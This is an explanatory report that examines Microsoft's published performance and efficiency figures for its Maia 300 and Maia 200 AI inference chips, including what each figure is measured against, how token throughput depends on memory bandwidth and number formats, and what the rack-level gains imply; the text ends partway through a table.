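# Microsoft's performance and efficiency figures for the Maia 300 AI chip, and what they are measured against

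## What Microsoft announced and how the speed of an AI chip is measured

Azure Maia 300 is an AI accelerator, a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Microsoft designed it for its own data centres and for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. The company also runs AI work on GPUs, the general-purpose AI processors that Nvidia and AMD sell, and its own chip could make it less dependent on them.

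Microsoft announced Maia 300 on 12 October 2026 and said it delivers up to seven times the output per rack, and 40% more output per megawatt. These figures have different baselines. For the sevenfold figure, Microsoft compared a rack of Maia 300 with a rack of Maia 200, its own previous chip, so the figure doesn't show how much faster Maia 300 is than a GPU from Nvidia or AMD. For the 40% figure, it compared Maia 300 with "leading GPU-based systems", which it did not name.

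### The launch and the timetable

Microsoft presented the chip at the OCP Global Summit in San Jose, as Kanchwala reported in *Microsoft Unveils Maia 300 AI Chip In A Bid To Cut Dependence* (2026). OCP is the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. Microsoft published two posts the same day. Scott Guthrie, an executive vice-president, set out the business plan in "Microsoft to expand Azure Maia system to multi-gigawatt deployments". Rani Borkar, president of Azure hardware systems and infrastructure, and Dighe described the engineering in *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture* (2026).

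The chip was not yet in service when Microsoft announced it. Production deployments begin in 2027, and the file name of the picture at the top of the engineering post contains the words "prototype chip". Peddie (2026), in *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference*, called the announcement "a plan with specifications attached". Microsoft may have run tests on prototypes, but it had no production fleet to measure, so none of the Maia 300 figures below come from one. Deutscher (2026), in *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator*, accordingly reported that Microsoft "estimates" the 40% and "expects" the sevenfold gain.

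Microsoft announced its first in-house accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023, and Maia 200 followed in January 2026. Techzine's *Microsoft's Azure Maia chief on the complex future of AI compute* had already reported before the October launch that Maia 300 was on the company's roadmap for 2027. In the same article, the Maia chief expected Maia 200 to stay useful for four or five years, so the two generations should be in use together for some time.

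The new information in October was the scale of deployment. Microsoft plans to deploy potentially more than a million of the chips in 2027, according to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft plans huge deployment of its own AI chips* (2026), and the company describes "multi-gigawatt deployments" starting that year. The two statements are roughly consistent. A rack holds 96 accelerators and draws up to 167 kilowatts, or about 1.74 kilowatts per accelerator, so a million of them would draw about 1.74 gigawatts. To reach several gigawatts, Microsoft would need to deploy well over a million chips, take more than one year, or count the power used by the rest of the building.

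Microsoft wants the Maia family to become the primary inference system for its own products and services. Maia 200 already runs work for the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant and for MAI, the company's in-house model team. Microsoft has scheduled GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, and Foundry, its platform for businesses building on AI models, to follow by the end of 2026. The chips run models from OpenAI and open-source families as well as Microsoft's own. It is unclear how much of Microsoft's AI work they do. Chiappetta (2026), in *Microsoft's Maia 300 AI Chip Aims To Make AI Cheaper And Faster*, described the Copilot workloads on Maia 200 as "limited", and Peddie noted that Microsoft has not said what share of its AI work Maia will take over and has named no outside customers.

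Microsoft was due to say more about the chip in November at Ignite, its conference for developers, according to 정 (2026), in *MS, 엔비디아 의존 줄인다⋯자체 AI 칩 '마이아 300' 공개*. The summary of InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) does not list Maia among the highlights, which include virtual machines on Cobalt 200, Microsoft's own general-purpose processor, a database called HorizonDB and Windows Server 2028.

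### The published figures

Four figures carry most of the case for the Maia chips. Three describe Maia 300 and one describes Maia 200.

| Figure | Hardware it describes | Baseline | Quantity compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 7 times | Maia 300, full rack of 96 accelerators | Maia 200 rack | Tokens per second from the whole rack |
| More than 2.5 times | Maia 300, full rack | Maia 200 rack | Performance per watt |
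| 40% more | Maia 300 | "Leading GPU-based systems", not named | Tokens per megawatt |
| 1.7 times | Maia 200 | Leading GPUs, not named | Tokens per watt, for AI features in Teams, Copilot and Cowork |

In these claims, "up to" marks the best case that Microsoft foresees, and "more than" marks a minimum. "Up to" is easily lost in retelling. Deutscher's article has "about seven times", which sounds like a typical result. Of the four figures, only the 1.7 concerns hardware that was running customers' requests when Microsoft published the number, and it comes with a named set of tasks. Reports of that figure differ slightly, since The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026) has "up to 1.7 times" and Chiappetta has 1.7 without a qualifier.

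The unit also differs between reports. Microsoft's 40% refers to tokens, but Reuters described it as "useful computing" and The Straits Times as "AI work". A token is not a fixed amount of computing, though both phrases are reasonable paraphrases for a general reader.

### Tokens, prefill and decode

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A short common word is usually one token, and a long or rare word is several. Because a model produces its reply one token at a time, tokens per second is the natural measure of how fast a system answers. A large model needs far more arithmetic and data for each token than a small one, so a chip's speed in tokens per second depends on the model it runs. It also depends on the length of the prompts and replies.

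Each request passes through two phases. In prefill, the system processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of them together, and the limit is usually its arithmetic speed. In decode, the system writes the reply. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chip has to run through the model again for each, and according to Peddie, this work often waits on data from memory.

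Accelerators process prompt tokens (prefill) faster than they generate reply tokens (decode), so a throughput figure that counts both is higher than one that counts only replies. Summarising a long contract is mostly prefill, while a chat with short questions and long answers is mostly decode. Microsoft's design allows for this difference by assigning separate groups of accelerators to the two phases and sizing each group independently. A rack's token output therefore depends partly on how well the split suits the incoming requests.

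### Why decode waits on memory

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. There are too many to keep inside the processor, so they are stored in HBM, stacks of fast memory mounted beside it. To write one token, the chip has to read the weights that token needs and the key-value state, a stored record of the conversation so far. Fetching these numbers takes longer than doing the arithmetic on them, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move out of HBM, tends to determine how fast the chip writes tokens.

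Microsoft's *Maia 200* (2026), the launch post for the earlier chip, also says that faster AI depends as much on supplying the processor with data as on FLOPS, the arithmetic operations per second that chip makers often advertise. For Maia 300, Microsoft lists a bandwidth of 18 terabytes per second and a memory capacity of 288 gigabytes per accelerator.

A simplified calculation shows what follows from this. Suppose the weights take up W gigabytes and the key-value state of each user takes up K gigabytes, and the chip serves n users at once. At each step it reads the weights once, reads every user's state, and writes one token for each user. With a bandwidth of B gigabytes per second:

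tokens per second for each user = B / (W + nK)

total tokens per second = nB / (W + nK)

The chip reads the weights, W, once per step whether it serves one user or a hundred, so with more users each read produces more tokens and total throughput rises. But each new user adds K to the data that the chip must read before anyone gets the next token, which slows everyone's reply.

This example uses Maia 300's published bandwidth and capacity and an invented model with 100 gigabytes of weights and 1 gigabyte of state per user. It assumes that the model fits on one accelerator, that arithmetic takes no time, and that the accelerator always draws its full 1.74-kilowatt share of the rack's power. The results are upper limits for this imaginary case and don't predict the chip's actual performance.

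| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second | Total per megawatt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 178 | 178 | 0.1 million |
| 100 | 90 | 9,000 | 5.2 million |
| 188 (memory full) | 62.5 | 11,750 | 6.8 million |
| 100, with every number stored in half the bits | 180 | 18,000 | 10.3 million |

From the top row to the second, output per megawatt rises about fiftyfold on the same hardware, but each user waits twice as long for every token. Going from 100 users to 188 adds another 31% per megawatt. That gain comes entirely from choosing to have more people share a chip, and it is not far from the 40% improvement over GPUs that Microsoft advertises.

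Real systems are more complicated. Large models run across many accelerators, which spend time exchanging data, and many models use only some of their weights for each token. Deutscher explains that Maia 300 also keeps data in a small, fast memory on the computing chips when it can, so that it accesses HBM less often. These complications don't remove the trade-off between total output and the speed each user sees.

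### Throughput against reply speed

Engineers call the chosen balance between the two an operating point, and the right one depends on the product. In a technical post about Maia 200, Microsoft described applications as sitting at different points along a frontier, with interactive copilots needing quick responses and bulk document summarising needing the most throughput at a given cost. Slow replies don't matter in an overnight batch job, but they do to someone watching a coding assistant type, who may pay to avoid them. SemiAnalysis, an AI hardware research firm, reported in its *InferenceX Articles* that premium-priced "fast modes" show users will pay more for faster tokens, and that OpenAI and other leading labs are evaluating specialised systems for that purpose.

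A comparison of two chips is therefore fair only if both run the same model at the same reply speed. If one chip serves many users slowly and the other serves a few users quickly, the slower one will look more efficient even if the chips are equally good. Nvidia has an interest in how people judge its products, but it concedes the general point in *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*: "Any single number only tells part of the story." It therefore publishes a curve for each model, showing the best throughput available at each reply speed. Like Microsoft, though, Nvidia also gives a single number on the same page: up to 25 times the performance per watt of its older Hopper generation.

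Independent testers report several units side by side for this reason. SemiAnalysis launched an open benchmark in October 2025, and *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) lists its units, including tokens per GPU, tokens per second for each user, cost per million tokens and tokens per provisioned megawatt. The first two together show how much reply speed a system gave up to reach its throughput.

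### Low-precision formats

The last row of the table above changes a different factor, the number of bits the chip uses to store each value. Models once used 16 or 32 bits per value, while FP8 uses eight and FP4 uses four. Halving the bits lets the same memory deliver twice as many values per second, so that row shows double the output of the 100-user row with no change in bandwidth. Borkar and Dighe describe the general effect: "Narrower representations reduce memory footprint and data movement". The saved memory also leaves room for longer conversations or more users on the same chip.

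Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so a model's weights must be rounded to fit, and the rounded model may answer worse than the original. MXFP4, a format that Maia 300 supports in hardware, reduces the problem by dividing the numbers into small blocks and giving each block its own scale factor, which stretches or shrinks the sixteen values to suit the numbers in that block. For storage, Maia 300 also supports formats below three bits, which the hardware converts before use.

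Interpreting the published figures requires knowing which model and number format each chip ran. If a new chip runs a model in four bits and an old chip runs the same model in eight, the format alone could make decode up to twice as fast on the new chip. Some of that gain is real if the old chip cannot use the four-bit format efficiently. Tokens per second does not measure whether the answers were equally good, so that needs a separate test.

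### Chip, rack and building

Throughput can be measured for one accelerator or for a whole rack, the cabinet in which a data centre mounts them. A Maia 300 rack holds 96 accelerators, twice as many as a Maia 200 rack, and Nvidia's GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs. Microsoft's sevenfold claim is about rack-scale token throughput, which rises when the chips get faster and also when the manufacturer fits more of them into the rack. Rack throughput is therefore a poor guide to how good the chip is, though a data-centre operator who is short of floor space may care about the total regardless of its cause.

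Dividing by power removes the effect of the cabinet's size, but the result depends on which components' power is counted. The narrowest choice is to count only the chips. Manufacturers publish a thermal design power (TDP) for each chip, which is the heat that its cooling must be able to remove. TDP leaves out everything else in the cabinet. In a Maia 300 rack, each tray of four accelerators also has its own host processor, memory and storage, and three further trays hold the switches that connect all 96 accelerators. Peddie's figure of about 1.7 kilowatts per accelerator includes all of this. Dividing the rack's tokens by the chips' TDP would give a higher efficiency than dividing them by the 167 kilowatts that the rack can draw.

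Measuring efficiency for the whole building also counts the power used by the cooling plant and the power lost in conversion from the grid, so the same rack can score differently in different places. Liquid removes more than 80% of a Maia 300 rack's heat, and air removes the rest. An operator can connect the liquid circuit to the building's water supply, or add a heat-exchanger unit and install the rack in an older hall that has only air cooling. The accelerators produce the same tokens in both halls, but cooling them may take different amounts of power.

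Even with the boundary fixed, an operator can count either the power the equipment draws over a day or the power reserved for it. "Provisioned" in SemiAnalysis's unit means reserved power. Reserved power is the larger number because it has to cover the peaks. It is also the one that matters to a company waiting for a grid connection, since it limits how many racks the site can hold.

"Tokens per megawatt" is shorthand for tokens per second per megawatt. A megawatt is one million joules per second, so the seconds cancel to leave tokens per million joules. Tokens per watt is the same quantity on a smaller scale, so a system that is 40% better per watt is also 40% better per megawatt, provided that both figures count the same equipment. People tend to use watts for chips and megawatts for sites, so a change of unit can be a sign that the figures count different equipment. InfoQ's *Microsoft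 Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that practitioners questioned this part of the Maia 300 announcement within days.

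## The Maia 200 figures: 30% more per dollar and 1.7 times the tokens per watt

Maia 200 is the baseline for Maia 300's sevenfold and 2.5-fold gains, and Microsoft has compared it with other hardware too. In January 2026 Microsoft said Maia 200 gives 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware in Microsoft's own fleet, three times the FP4 performance of Amazon's Trainium 3, and more FP8 performance than Google's seventh-generation TPU. In October it added that the chip produces 1.7 times as many tokens per watt as leading GPUs. Microsoft names the rival chips when it compares rated peak FP4 and FP8 performance, but not when it compares performance per dollar or tokens per watt, which matter more to anyone running a data centre.

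### The chip and its rack

Microsoft launched Maia 200 on 26 January 2026. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes it on a 3-nanometre process as a single piece of silicon, close to the largest that chipmaking equipment can print.

| Specification | Maia 200 |
| --- | --- |
| Transistors | More than 140 billion |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB of HBM3e in six stacks |
| Memory bandwidth | 7 TB/s |
| Fast memory on the processor itself | 272 MB |
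| Peak arithmetic in FP4 | 10,145 teraFLOPS |
| Peak arithmetic in FP8 | 5,072 teraFLOPS |
| Peak arithmetic in BF16, a 16-bit format | About 1,270 teraFLOPS |
| Network bandwidth | 1.4 TB/s in each direction |
| TDP | 750 watts |
| Largest cluster | 6,144 accelerators |

A teraFLOPS is a trillion FLOPS, and a petaFLOPS is a thousand teraFLOPS. The BF16 figure comes from *Microsoft Azure Maia 200 Inference Accelerator*, an analyst's note from NAND Research. It agrees with *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026), which says the chip is eight times as fast in FP4 as in BF16.

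Maia 200's memory capacity and bandwidth limit how fast it can reply to each user. In a technical paper from August 2026, Microsoft gives examples of the service targets that its inference systems have to meet. The first token of a reply has to arrive within 300 to 4,000 milliseconds, and each further token within 20 to 30 milliseconds, which is 33 to 50 tokens per second for each user. At 7 terabytes per second, Maia 200 needs about 31 milliseconds to read all 216 gigabytes of its memory once. If weights and conversations fill the memory and each step reads all of it, the chip can generate about 32 tokens per second for each user. That is just short of the slow end of the range, and faster replies would require keeping less data on each chip.

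Microsoft mounts the accelerators in trays of four, and each tray has one Cobalt 200 host processor. The launch posts don't include the number of accelerators per rack, but Microsoft showed a slide in August with 128 racks holding about 6,000 chips, according to ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Dividing the full cluster of 6,144 accelerators by 128 gives 48 per rack, or 12 trays.

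Neither Microsoft's launch post nor the longer technical post gives the rack's power draw. Forty-eight chips at 750 watts come to 36 kilowatts, but this leaves out the 12 host processors, their memory, the network switches and the cooling equipment in the rack. Dighe and Levin say the rack follows the same standard for power and dimensions as Azure's GPU racks and can go into halls with either air or liquid cooling, but an operator can't work out the rack's power draw from that.

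### Rated peaks against Amazon and Google

Microsoft called Maia 200 "the most performant, first-party silicon from any hyperscaler" in its launch post. Hyperscalers are the companies with the largest cloud businesses, and first-party silicon means chips they design for themselves, so the category excludes Nvidia and AMD, whose GPUs do much of Azure's AI work. Microsoft compared its chip with Amazon's and Google's in a table of peak specifications.

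The table gives Maia 200 a larger lead over Amazon's Trainium 3 than the text does. Briefly's *Microsoft launches its second generation AI inference chip, Maia 200* reproduces the FP4 figures, 10,145 teraFLOPS for Maia 200 and 2,517 for Trainium 3. Maia 200's figure is about four times as high, but Microsoft wrote "three times". Microsoft may have meant three times *more*, which equals four times as much, or it may have rounded down to be safe.

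Half of that fourfold lead comes from the number format. Maia 200 runs twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8, while Trainium 3 has the same rated peak in both, so storing numbers in four bits doesn't speed up its arithmetic. If a model needs eight bits to give good answers, Maia 200's rated lead over Trainium 3 shrinks to a factor of two. Its FP8 lead over Google's TPU is 10%, at 5,072 teraFLOPS to 4,614.

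A rated peak is the speed a chip would reach if all its arithmetic units were busy all the time. During decode they usually aren't. Maia 200 can do 10,145 trillion FP4 operations in the time it takes to read 7 trillion bytes from HBM, or about 1,450 operations for every byte. An FP4 weight takes up half a byte, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition per user. That makes four operations per byte for each user. About 360 users would have to share every read of the weights before arithmetic, and not memory, became the limit:

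1,450 / 4 ≈ 360

Even this figure is too low, because it leaves out the stored conversation that the chip must also read for each user. The rated peak matters more in prefill.

Microsoft's August paper also divides the chip's peak FP4 performance by its TDP to get about 13.3 teraFLOPS per watt. This figure doesn't account for time the chip spends waiting on memory, so it has no fixed relation to tokens per watt.

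None of Microsoft's comparisons with Amazon and Google involves price. The headline of ITPro's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator* combines them with Microsoft's separate claim about performance per dollar, making it appear that Microsoft claimed better performance per dollar than both companies.

### How near the chip comes to its peaks

Microsoft presented measurements in August 2026 at Hot Chips, an annual conference where companies explain their processor designs. The measurements cover the basic operations that make up a language model.

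ServeTheHome reported that Maia 200 gets very close to its theoretical maximum in matrix multiplication, the operation that accounts for most of a model's arithmetic. Memory bandwidth sets that maximum for small jobs, and the arithmetic units set it for large ones. A result near the limit in both cases is good evidence that the ratings are accurate and that Microsoft's software can make use of the hardware.

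Attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones, reached 1.65 petaFLOPS, a third of the chip's rated FP8 peak or a sixth of its FP4 peak. ServeTheHome doesn't give the number format, but 1.65 petaFLOPS is above the chip's BF16 rating, so at least part of the calculation must have used a format with fewer bits. Attention mixes matrix multiplication with operations that the fast matrix units can't do, which helps to explain the lower speed. It also takes up a growing share of the work as prompts get longer, so Maia 200 will fall further short of its advertised 10 petaFLOPS on a long document than on a short question, even in prefill.

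The network results show a similar spread. When all the chips in a group add up their partial results, data moves at almost 1.3 terabytes per second, close to the 1.4 terabytes per second that each chip can send. When every chip sends different data to every other chip, the rate peaks at 655 gigabytes per second. Mixture-of-experts models often need this second pattern because they send each token to a few specialised parts of the model, which sit on different chips. Microsoft describes such models as a main design target for Maia 200.

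Microsoft ran all these tests itself. ServeTheHome reports no tokens per second for a complete model and no comparison with a GPU, so the talk supports the chip's specifications but provides no further evidence for the claims about performance per dollar and tokens per watt.

### Thirty percent more per dollar

Microsoft's baseline for the 30% is "the latest generation hardware in our fleet today". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a gain over the original Maia chip, Maia 100, and All About Circuits reported a gain over Microsoft's "prior-generation AI silicon", which would also mean Maia 100. NAND Research left open which hardware Microsoft meant, and pointed out that a comparison with Maia 100 would have little practical use because Microsoft never made that chip generally available.

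Maia 100 is unlikely to be the baseline. According to NAND Research, Maia 200 has 3.9 times the memory bandwidth and 3.4 times the memory capacity of Maia 100. Decode speed depends heavily on bandwidth, so a gain of only 30% per dollar would mean Maia 200 costs far more than Maia 100 or performs far below its specifications. Maia 100 was also announced in 2023 and was not the latest hardware Microsoft had in January 2026.

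Microsoft was clearer in its August paper, where it wrote that "internal data suggests" a saving of 30% in cost and 15% in energy "compared to any other AI accelerator in Microsoft's fleet". The fleet includes Nvidia and AMD GPUs, so on a plain reading Maia 200 beats all of them on cost. Microsoft still doesn't say which GPU came closest. In January it can't have been Nvidia's Vera Rubin, since Converge Digest dates Microsoft's first Vera Rubin system to March 2026. By August Microsoft had at least one such system running, though perhaps too few to count as part of the fleet.

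The two versions of the 30% figure also imply different gains. A system that does 30% more work per dollar does the same work for 1/1.3 of the cost, a saving of 23%. A system that saves 30% of the cost does 1/0.7 times as much work per dollar, or 43% more. Because the number is the same in both versions, it seems more likely that somebody treated them as equivalent than that Maia 200 improved between January and August.

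Cost here means total cost of ownership, which is the price of the hardware plus the power, space and upkeep it needs over its life. Microsoft designs Maia itself and pays others to make it, while the price of a GPU includes Nvidia's or AMD's profit. A cheaper chip can therefore do more work per dollar without being faster. If a GPU system costs 100 units and does 100 units of work, a Maia system that costs 60 and does 78 is 22% slower but does 30% more work per dollar. Engineering gains and avoiding another company's margin both save Microsoft money, but it hasn't published the prices or speeds behind its figure, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributes.

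The assumed lifetime matters too. The Maia chief estimates four to five years, and a chip used for five years does 25% more work per dollar of purchase price than one used for four. That difference is almost as large as the claimed 30% gain. It cancels out if Microsoft assumes the same lifetime for its GPUs, but the company doesn't say whether it does.

It is also unclear what Microsoft had measured by January. The launch post says Maia 200 is deployed in a data-centre region near Des Moines, Iowa, with one near Phoenix, Arizona, to follow, but it mostly describes the chip's work in the future tense, saying it "will serve" OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and other models. CRN's *Microsoft Takes On AWS, Google And Nvidia With Maia 200 AI Chip* described the systems as already powering Copilot and Foundry, but even if that is right, they had not been in service long. Microsoft had simulated the design in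 detail before it received the first packaged chips, and had models running within days of receiving them, so the 30% figure could be based on simulation, early tests or both.

Customers may not see any of the gain. NAND Research noted that their improvement depends on what Microsoft charges, and Microsoft had published no prices at launch.

### 1.7 times the tokens per watt

Microsoft's October claim covers core AI features in Teams (its meeting and chat software), Copilot and Cowork (an assistant for longer office tasks). The claim is based on token counts, unlike the January comparisons with Amazon and Google, which used rated arithmetic performance.

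Microsoft hasn't said which GPUs it compared Maia 200 with, which models or features it ran, or how fast the replies were. Any of these could change the result substantially, especially the GPU. Nvidia claims gains of up to 25 times per watt over its older Hopper generation, so a chip 1.7 times as efficient as one generation could be well behind the next. "Leading" suggests a recent product, but Microsoft has bought several generations of GPUs and may still count more than one as leading.

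The August paper makes the 1.7 figure harder to interpret. It reports a 15% energy saving for the same chip, which is equivalent to about 1.18 times as much work per unit of energy (1/0.85), while a factor of 1.7 would mean a 41% saving. Microsoft published the two figures seven weeks apart.

Both figures could be correct. The 15% applies to "any other" accelerator in the fleet, so it may be the margin over the most efficient of them, while the 1.7 may be measured against a less efficient one. The 15% may also average over many kinds of work, while the 1.7 covers a few features in three products. Better software could explain some of the difference, especially if Microsoft's engineers collected the paper's data long before it appeared, but software would have had to improve efficiency by another 44% to explain all of it. The 1.18 is the safer number for estimating what Maia 200 saves across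 all of Microsoft's AI work, although the phrase behind it, "internal data suggests", also gives little detail about the measurement.

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of workload can matter. Let p be the share of the GPU's energy that goes on prefill. Suppose Maia 200 is a times as efficient as the GPU in prefill and b times as efficient in decode. For the same work, its overall advantage is:

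gain = 1 / (p/a + (1 − p)/b)

Suppose, for illustration, that Maia 200's gain is 2 in prefill (a) and 1.2 in decode (b). The overall gain is 1.76 if the requests are such that prefill uses 80% of the GPU's energy, and 1.30 if it uses 20%. Summarizing a one-hour Teams meeting would be nearly all prefill, with about 9,000 spoken words as input and a few hundred as output. Microsoft hasn't published the mix of prefill and decode for Teams, Copilot and Cowork. It also hasn't published Maia 200's advantage in each phase, which could just as well be larger in decode.

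Microsoft was free to choose which products to report, and it also decides which work to give to Maia. Signal65's *Azure Maia 200 and the New Era of Hyperscaler Inference Silicon* (2026), an analyst's editorial, described a mixed fleet in which Microsoft can use Maia where the software and the workload suit it, and keep Nvidia and AMD hardware for the rest. The features on Maia are therefore likely to be the ones that run best there. Moving the remaining work to Maia would probably bring a smaller gain, and might bring a loss.

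Microsoft has a good argument for measuring Maia 200 on Teams traffic. It pays the power bill for Teams, and a public benchmark uses a standard model and standard requests, which may look nothing like that traffic. In the August paper, Microsoft says it designed Maia 200 "to run a very defined workload", though it adds that the chip isn't overspecialised. If the chip does that job with 41% less energy than the GPUs Microsoft would otherwise use, it is a success for Microsoft. But other companies, with other models and users, can't infer from the figure what to expect.

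Another uncertainty is whether the per-watt result counts the power of the chips alone or of the whole rack, which Microsoft doesn't say. Maia 200's network controller is on the chip and included in its 750 watts, whereas many GPU systems use separate network cards. Dighe and Levin present the saving on those cards as one of the design's advantages. Counting only the chips would be unfair to Maia because it would leave out the GPU systems' network cards. A whole-rack count would include those cards and so give Maia credit for not needing them.

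The headline of 观点新媒体's *微软自研AI加速器Maia200投入规模化生产 每瓦token处理量最高提升1.7倍* (2026), from 18 November, gives the figure as "up to" 1.7 times, as The Straits Times did in October. If Microsoft meant "up to", some of the features gained less.

### Production use and outside tests

Maia 200 has been in service for most of 2026, but the scale is unclear. In January Microsoft described it as deployed, and in August as "in production in the fleet today". But ServeTheHome, covering the Hot Chips talk on the day, wrote that Microsoft was still preparing to deploy it. In October Chiappetta reported that the chip was running in the United States, Europe and Australia. In November 观点新媒体 presented production at scale as new, along with the chip's use for Microsoft's largest frontier models.

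These accounts are consistent if Microsoft began with a few racks in January and expanded slowly. In that case, the 1.7 figure comes from a limited deployment, and the largest models, which need many chips exchanging data, may have contributed little to it. Production use shows that the chip is reliable enough for paying customers, in several regions and with models from more than one developer. Microsoft has not released the operating data needed to calculate the chip's efficiency in production, such as tokens served and energy used over a month.

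Nobody outside Microsoft appears to have published measurements of Maia 200's token throughput or power. At launch, TechInformed noted that the chip had no public Azure product, no price and no date for general availability. Microsoft invited developers, AI start-ups and academics to apply for a preview of its programming tools, which include a simulator and a cost calculator. But the simulator reproduces Microsoft's own model of the chip, so its results wouldn't be an independent check.

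Microsoft plans to offer access to Maia through Foundry at the end of 2026, which would let customers time the replies from a model running on the chip. They couldn't see how many other users were sharing the accelerators or how much power the rack was drawing. To check the figure of 1.7 times the tokens per watt, a tester would need both numbers from Microsoft, or their own rack with a power meter.

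## Seven times the tokens per rack

A Maia 300 rack holds twice as many accelerators as a Maia 200 rack, so a sevenfold gain requires each Maia 300 to produce about 3.5 times as many tokens as a Maia 200. If both chips do the same work in the same way, faster memory accounts for at most a 2.57-fold gain per chip. The remaining factor of about 1.36 could come from serving more users at once or from storing the model in fewer bits, though the comparison would be less fair if only the new rack used fewer bits.

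### How the claim changed in the retelling

Chiappetta kept Microsoft's qualifiers, reporting that a full 96-accelerator rack gives "up to 7x the rack-scale token throughput" of Maia 200. The figure is for a full rack, and a partly filled one would produce less.

The headline in the Austrian newspaper Heute, *Microsoft-Chip Maia 300 schafft 7-fachen KI-Durchsatz* (2026), omits all of this and credits the chip itself with seven times the AI throughput, twice what Microsoft claims for each accelerator. Deutscher compares a Maia 300 rack with "a system equipped with" Maia 200. "System" could also mean a single tray of four accelerators, in which case the new rack would have 24 times as many chips for seven times the output. Peddie specifies a Maia 200 rack as the baseline.

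### The new chip and rack

Maia 200 is a single piece of silicon, while Maia 300 combines several smaller pieces, called chiplets, in one package. Four chiplets do the computing, and TSMC makes these on N2P, a 2-nanometre process. Memory controllers and input-output circuits are on separate chiplets, and another chiplet manages power and collects operating data. Eight stacks of HBM4, a newer generation of HBM, surround the computing chiplets. *Microsoft Maia 300* (Schilling, 2026) puts the chip's power at 1 kilowatt, compared with 750 watts for Maia 200.

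| | Maia 200 | Maia 300 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerators per rack | 48 | 96 | 2 |
| Memory bandwidth per accelerator | 7 TB/s | 18 TB/s | 2.57 |
| Memory capacity per accelerator | 216 GB | 288 GB | 1.33 |
| Peak arithmetic per accelerator | 10.1 petaFLOPS in FP4 | Up to 36% more | Up to 1.36 |
| Memory bandwidth per rack | 336 TB/s | 1,728 TB/s | 5.14 |
| Memory capacity per rack | 10.4 TB | 27.6 TB | 2.67 |

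The 3.5-fold gain per accelerator assumes that the Maia 200 rack held 48 accelerators. Microsoft's August paper supports that number, since it describes 48 accelerators in 12 trays connected to each first-level network switch. But only the Maia 300 rack is described as "full". If the Maia 200 rack in the comparison was partly empty, the gain per accelerator is less than 3.5-fold.

Peddie gives the 36% rise in computation directly after a figure for the whole rack, but it must refer to one accelerator. If a rack with twice as many chips had only 36% more computing power, each new chip would be about a third slower than the old one.

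### What faster memory and arithmetic can explain

Engineers use a method called the roofline model to work out how fast a chip could possibly do a job. Suppose the job needs F arithmetic operations and the chip has to read M bytes from memory. With a peak arithmetic speed of C and a memory bandwidth of B, the arithmetic takes at least F/C seconds and the reading at least M/B seconds. A well-programmed chip does both at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the total:

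shortest possible time = the larger of F/C and M/B

If reading data from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, the job is memory-bound. Raising the bandwidth from 7 to 18 terabytes per second makes such a job at most 2.57 times as fast. Faster arithmetic doesn't help, because the arithmetic units were already waiting for data. If the arithmetic takes longer, the job is compute-bound and becomes at most 1.36 times as fast. Decode is usually memory-bound, and prefill is usually compute-bound.

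Some jobs are memory-bound on Maia 200 but compute-bound on Maia 300. According to Microsoft's August paper, an FP8 job on Maia 200 is compute-bound when it needs more than 674 operations for every byte it reads. Maia 300's bandwidth grew more than its arithmetic speed, so its threshold should be about half as high, near 360. A job that needs 500 operations per byte is between the two thresholds, so its gain is between 1.36 and 2.57.

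A real service mixes both kinds of work. Let m be the share of Maia 200's time that goes on memory-bound work. Then the largest possible gain per accelerator is:

gain = 1 / (m/2.57 + (1 − m)/1.36)

| Share of Maia 200's time in memory-bound work | Largest gain per accelerator | Largest gain per rack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.36 | 2.7 |
| Half | 1.78 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 2.18 | 4.4 |
| All | 2.57 | 5.1 |

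No mix gives more than a 2.57-fold gain per accelerator, or 5.14-fold per rack. Peddie is right that the memory figures explain "much" of the sevenfold gain, but they leave a factor of at least 1.36 (7/5.14) unexplained.

That number is the same as the gain in peak arithmetic, but the match is a coincidence of the specifications. Although 2.57 × 1.36 is almost exactly 3.5, multiplying the two improvements is wrong because no part of the work speeds up by both factors. Suppose that in a decode step Maia 200 needs 10 milliseconds to read its data and 2 milliseconds for arithmetic. On Maia 300, the reading takes 3.9 milliseconds and the arithmetic 1.5. Because the two overlap, the time for the step falls from 10 milliseconds to 3.9, a gain of 2.57. If the chip did one after the other, the total would fall from 12 milliseconds to 5.4, a gain of 2.2.

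The roofline limit applies when the chips do the same amount of work and get equally close to their peaks. Maia 300 can exceed 2.57 if it reads fewer bytes per token or wastes less of its bandwidth.

### More users on each accelerator

More memory leaves room for more users' stored conversations. Each read of the model's weights serves all users at once, so with more users the chip reads fewer bytes of weights per token. Memory capacity rises by only a third, but the weights take up the same space as before, so the room left for users can grow by much more than a third.

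Microsoft says it designed Maia 200 mainly for models with around a trillion weights. At four bits each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, so a tray of four accelerators could hold one copy, with 125 gigabytes on each. This leaves 91 gigabytes for users on each Maia 200 and 163 gigabytes on each Maia 300, or 1.79 times as much.

The table below illustrates the combined effect of this and the higher bandwidth, assuming full memory, the same number format on both chips and no time lost exchanging data. It also assumes that each step reads all the weights, which is roughly true even of mixture-of-experts models when there are enough users to keep every part of the model in use.

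| Accelerators sharing one copy of the model | Weights on each | Gain in users per accelerator | Gain in tokens per accelerator | Gain in tokens per rack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 125 GB | 1.79 | 3.45 | 6.9 |
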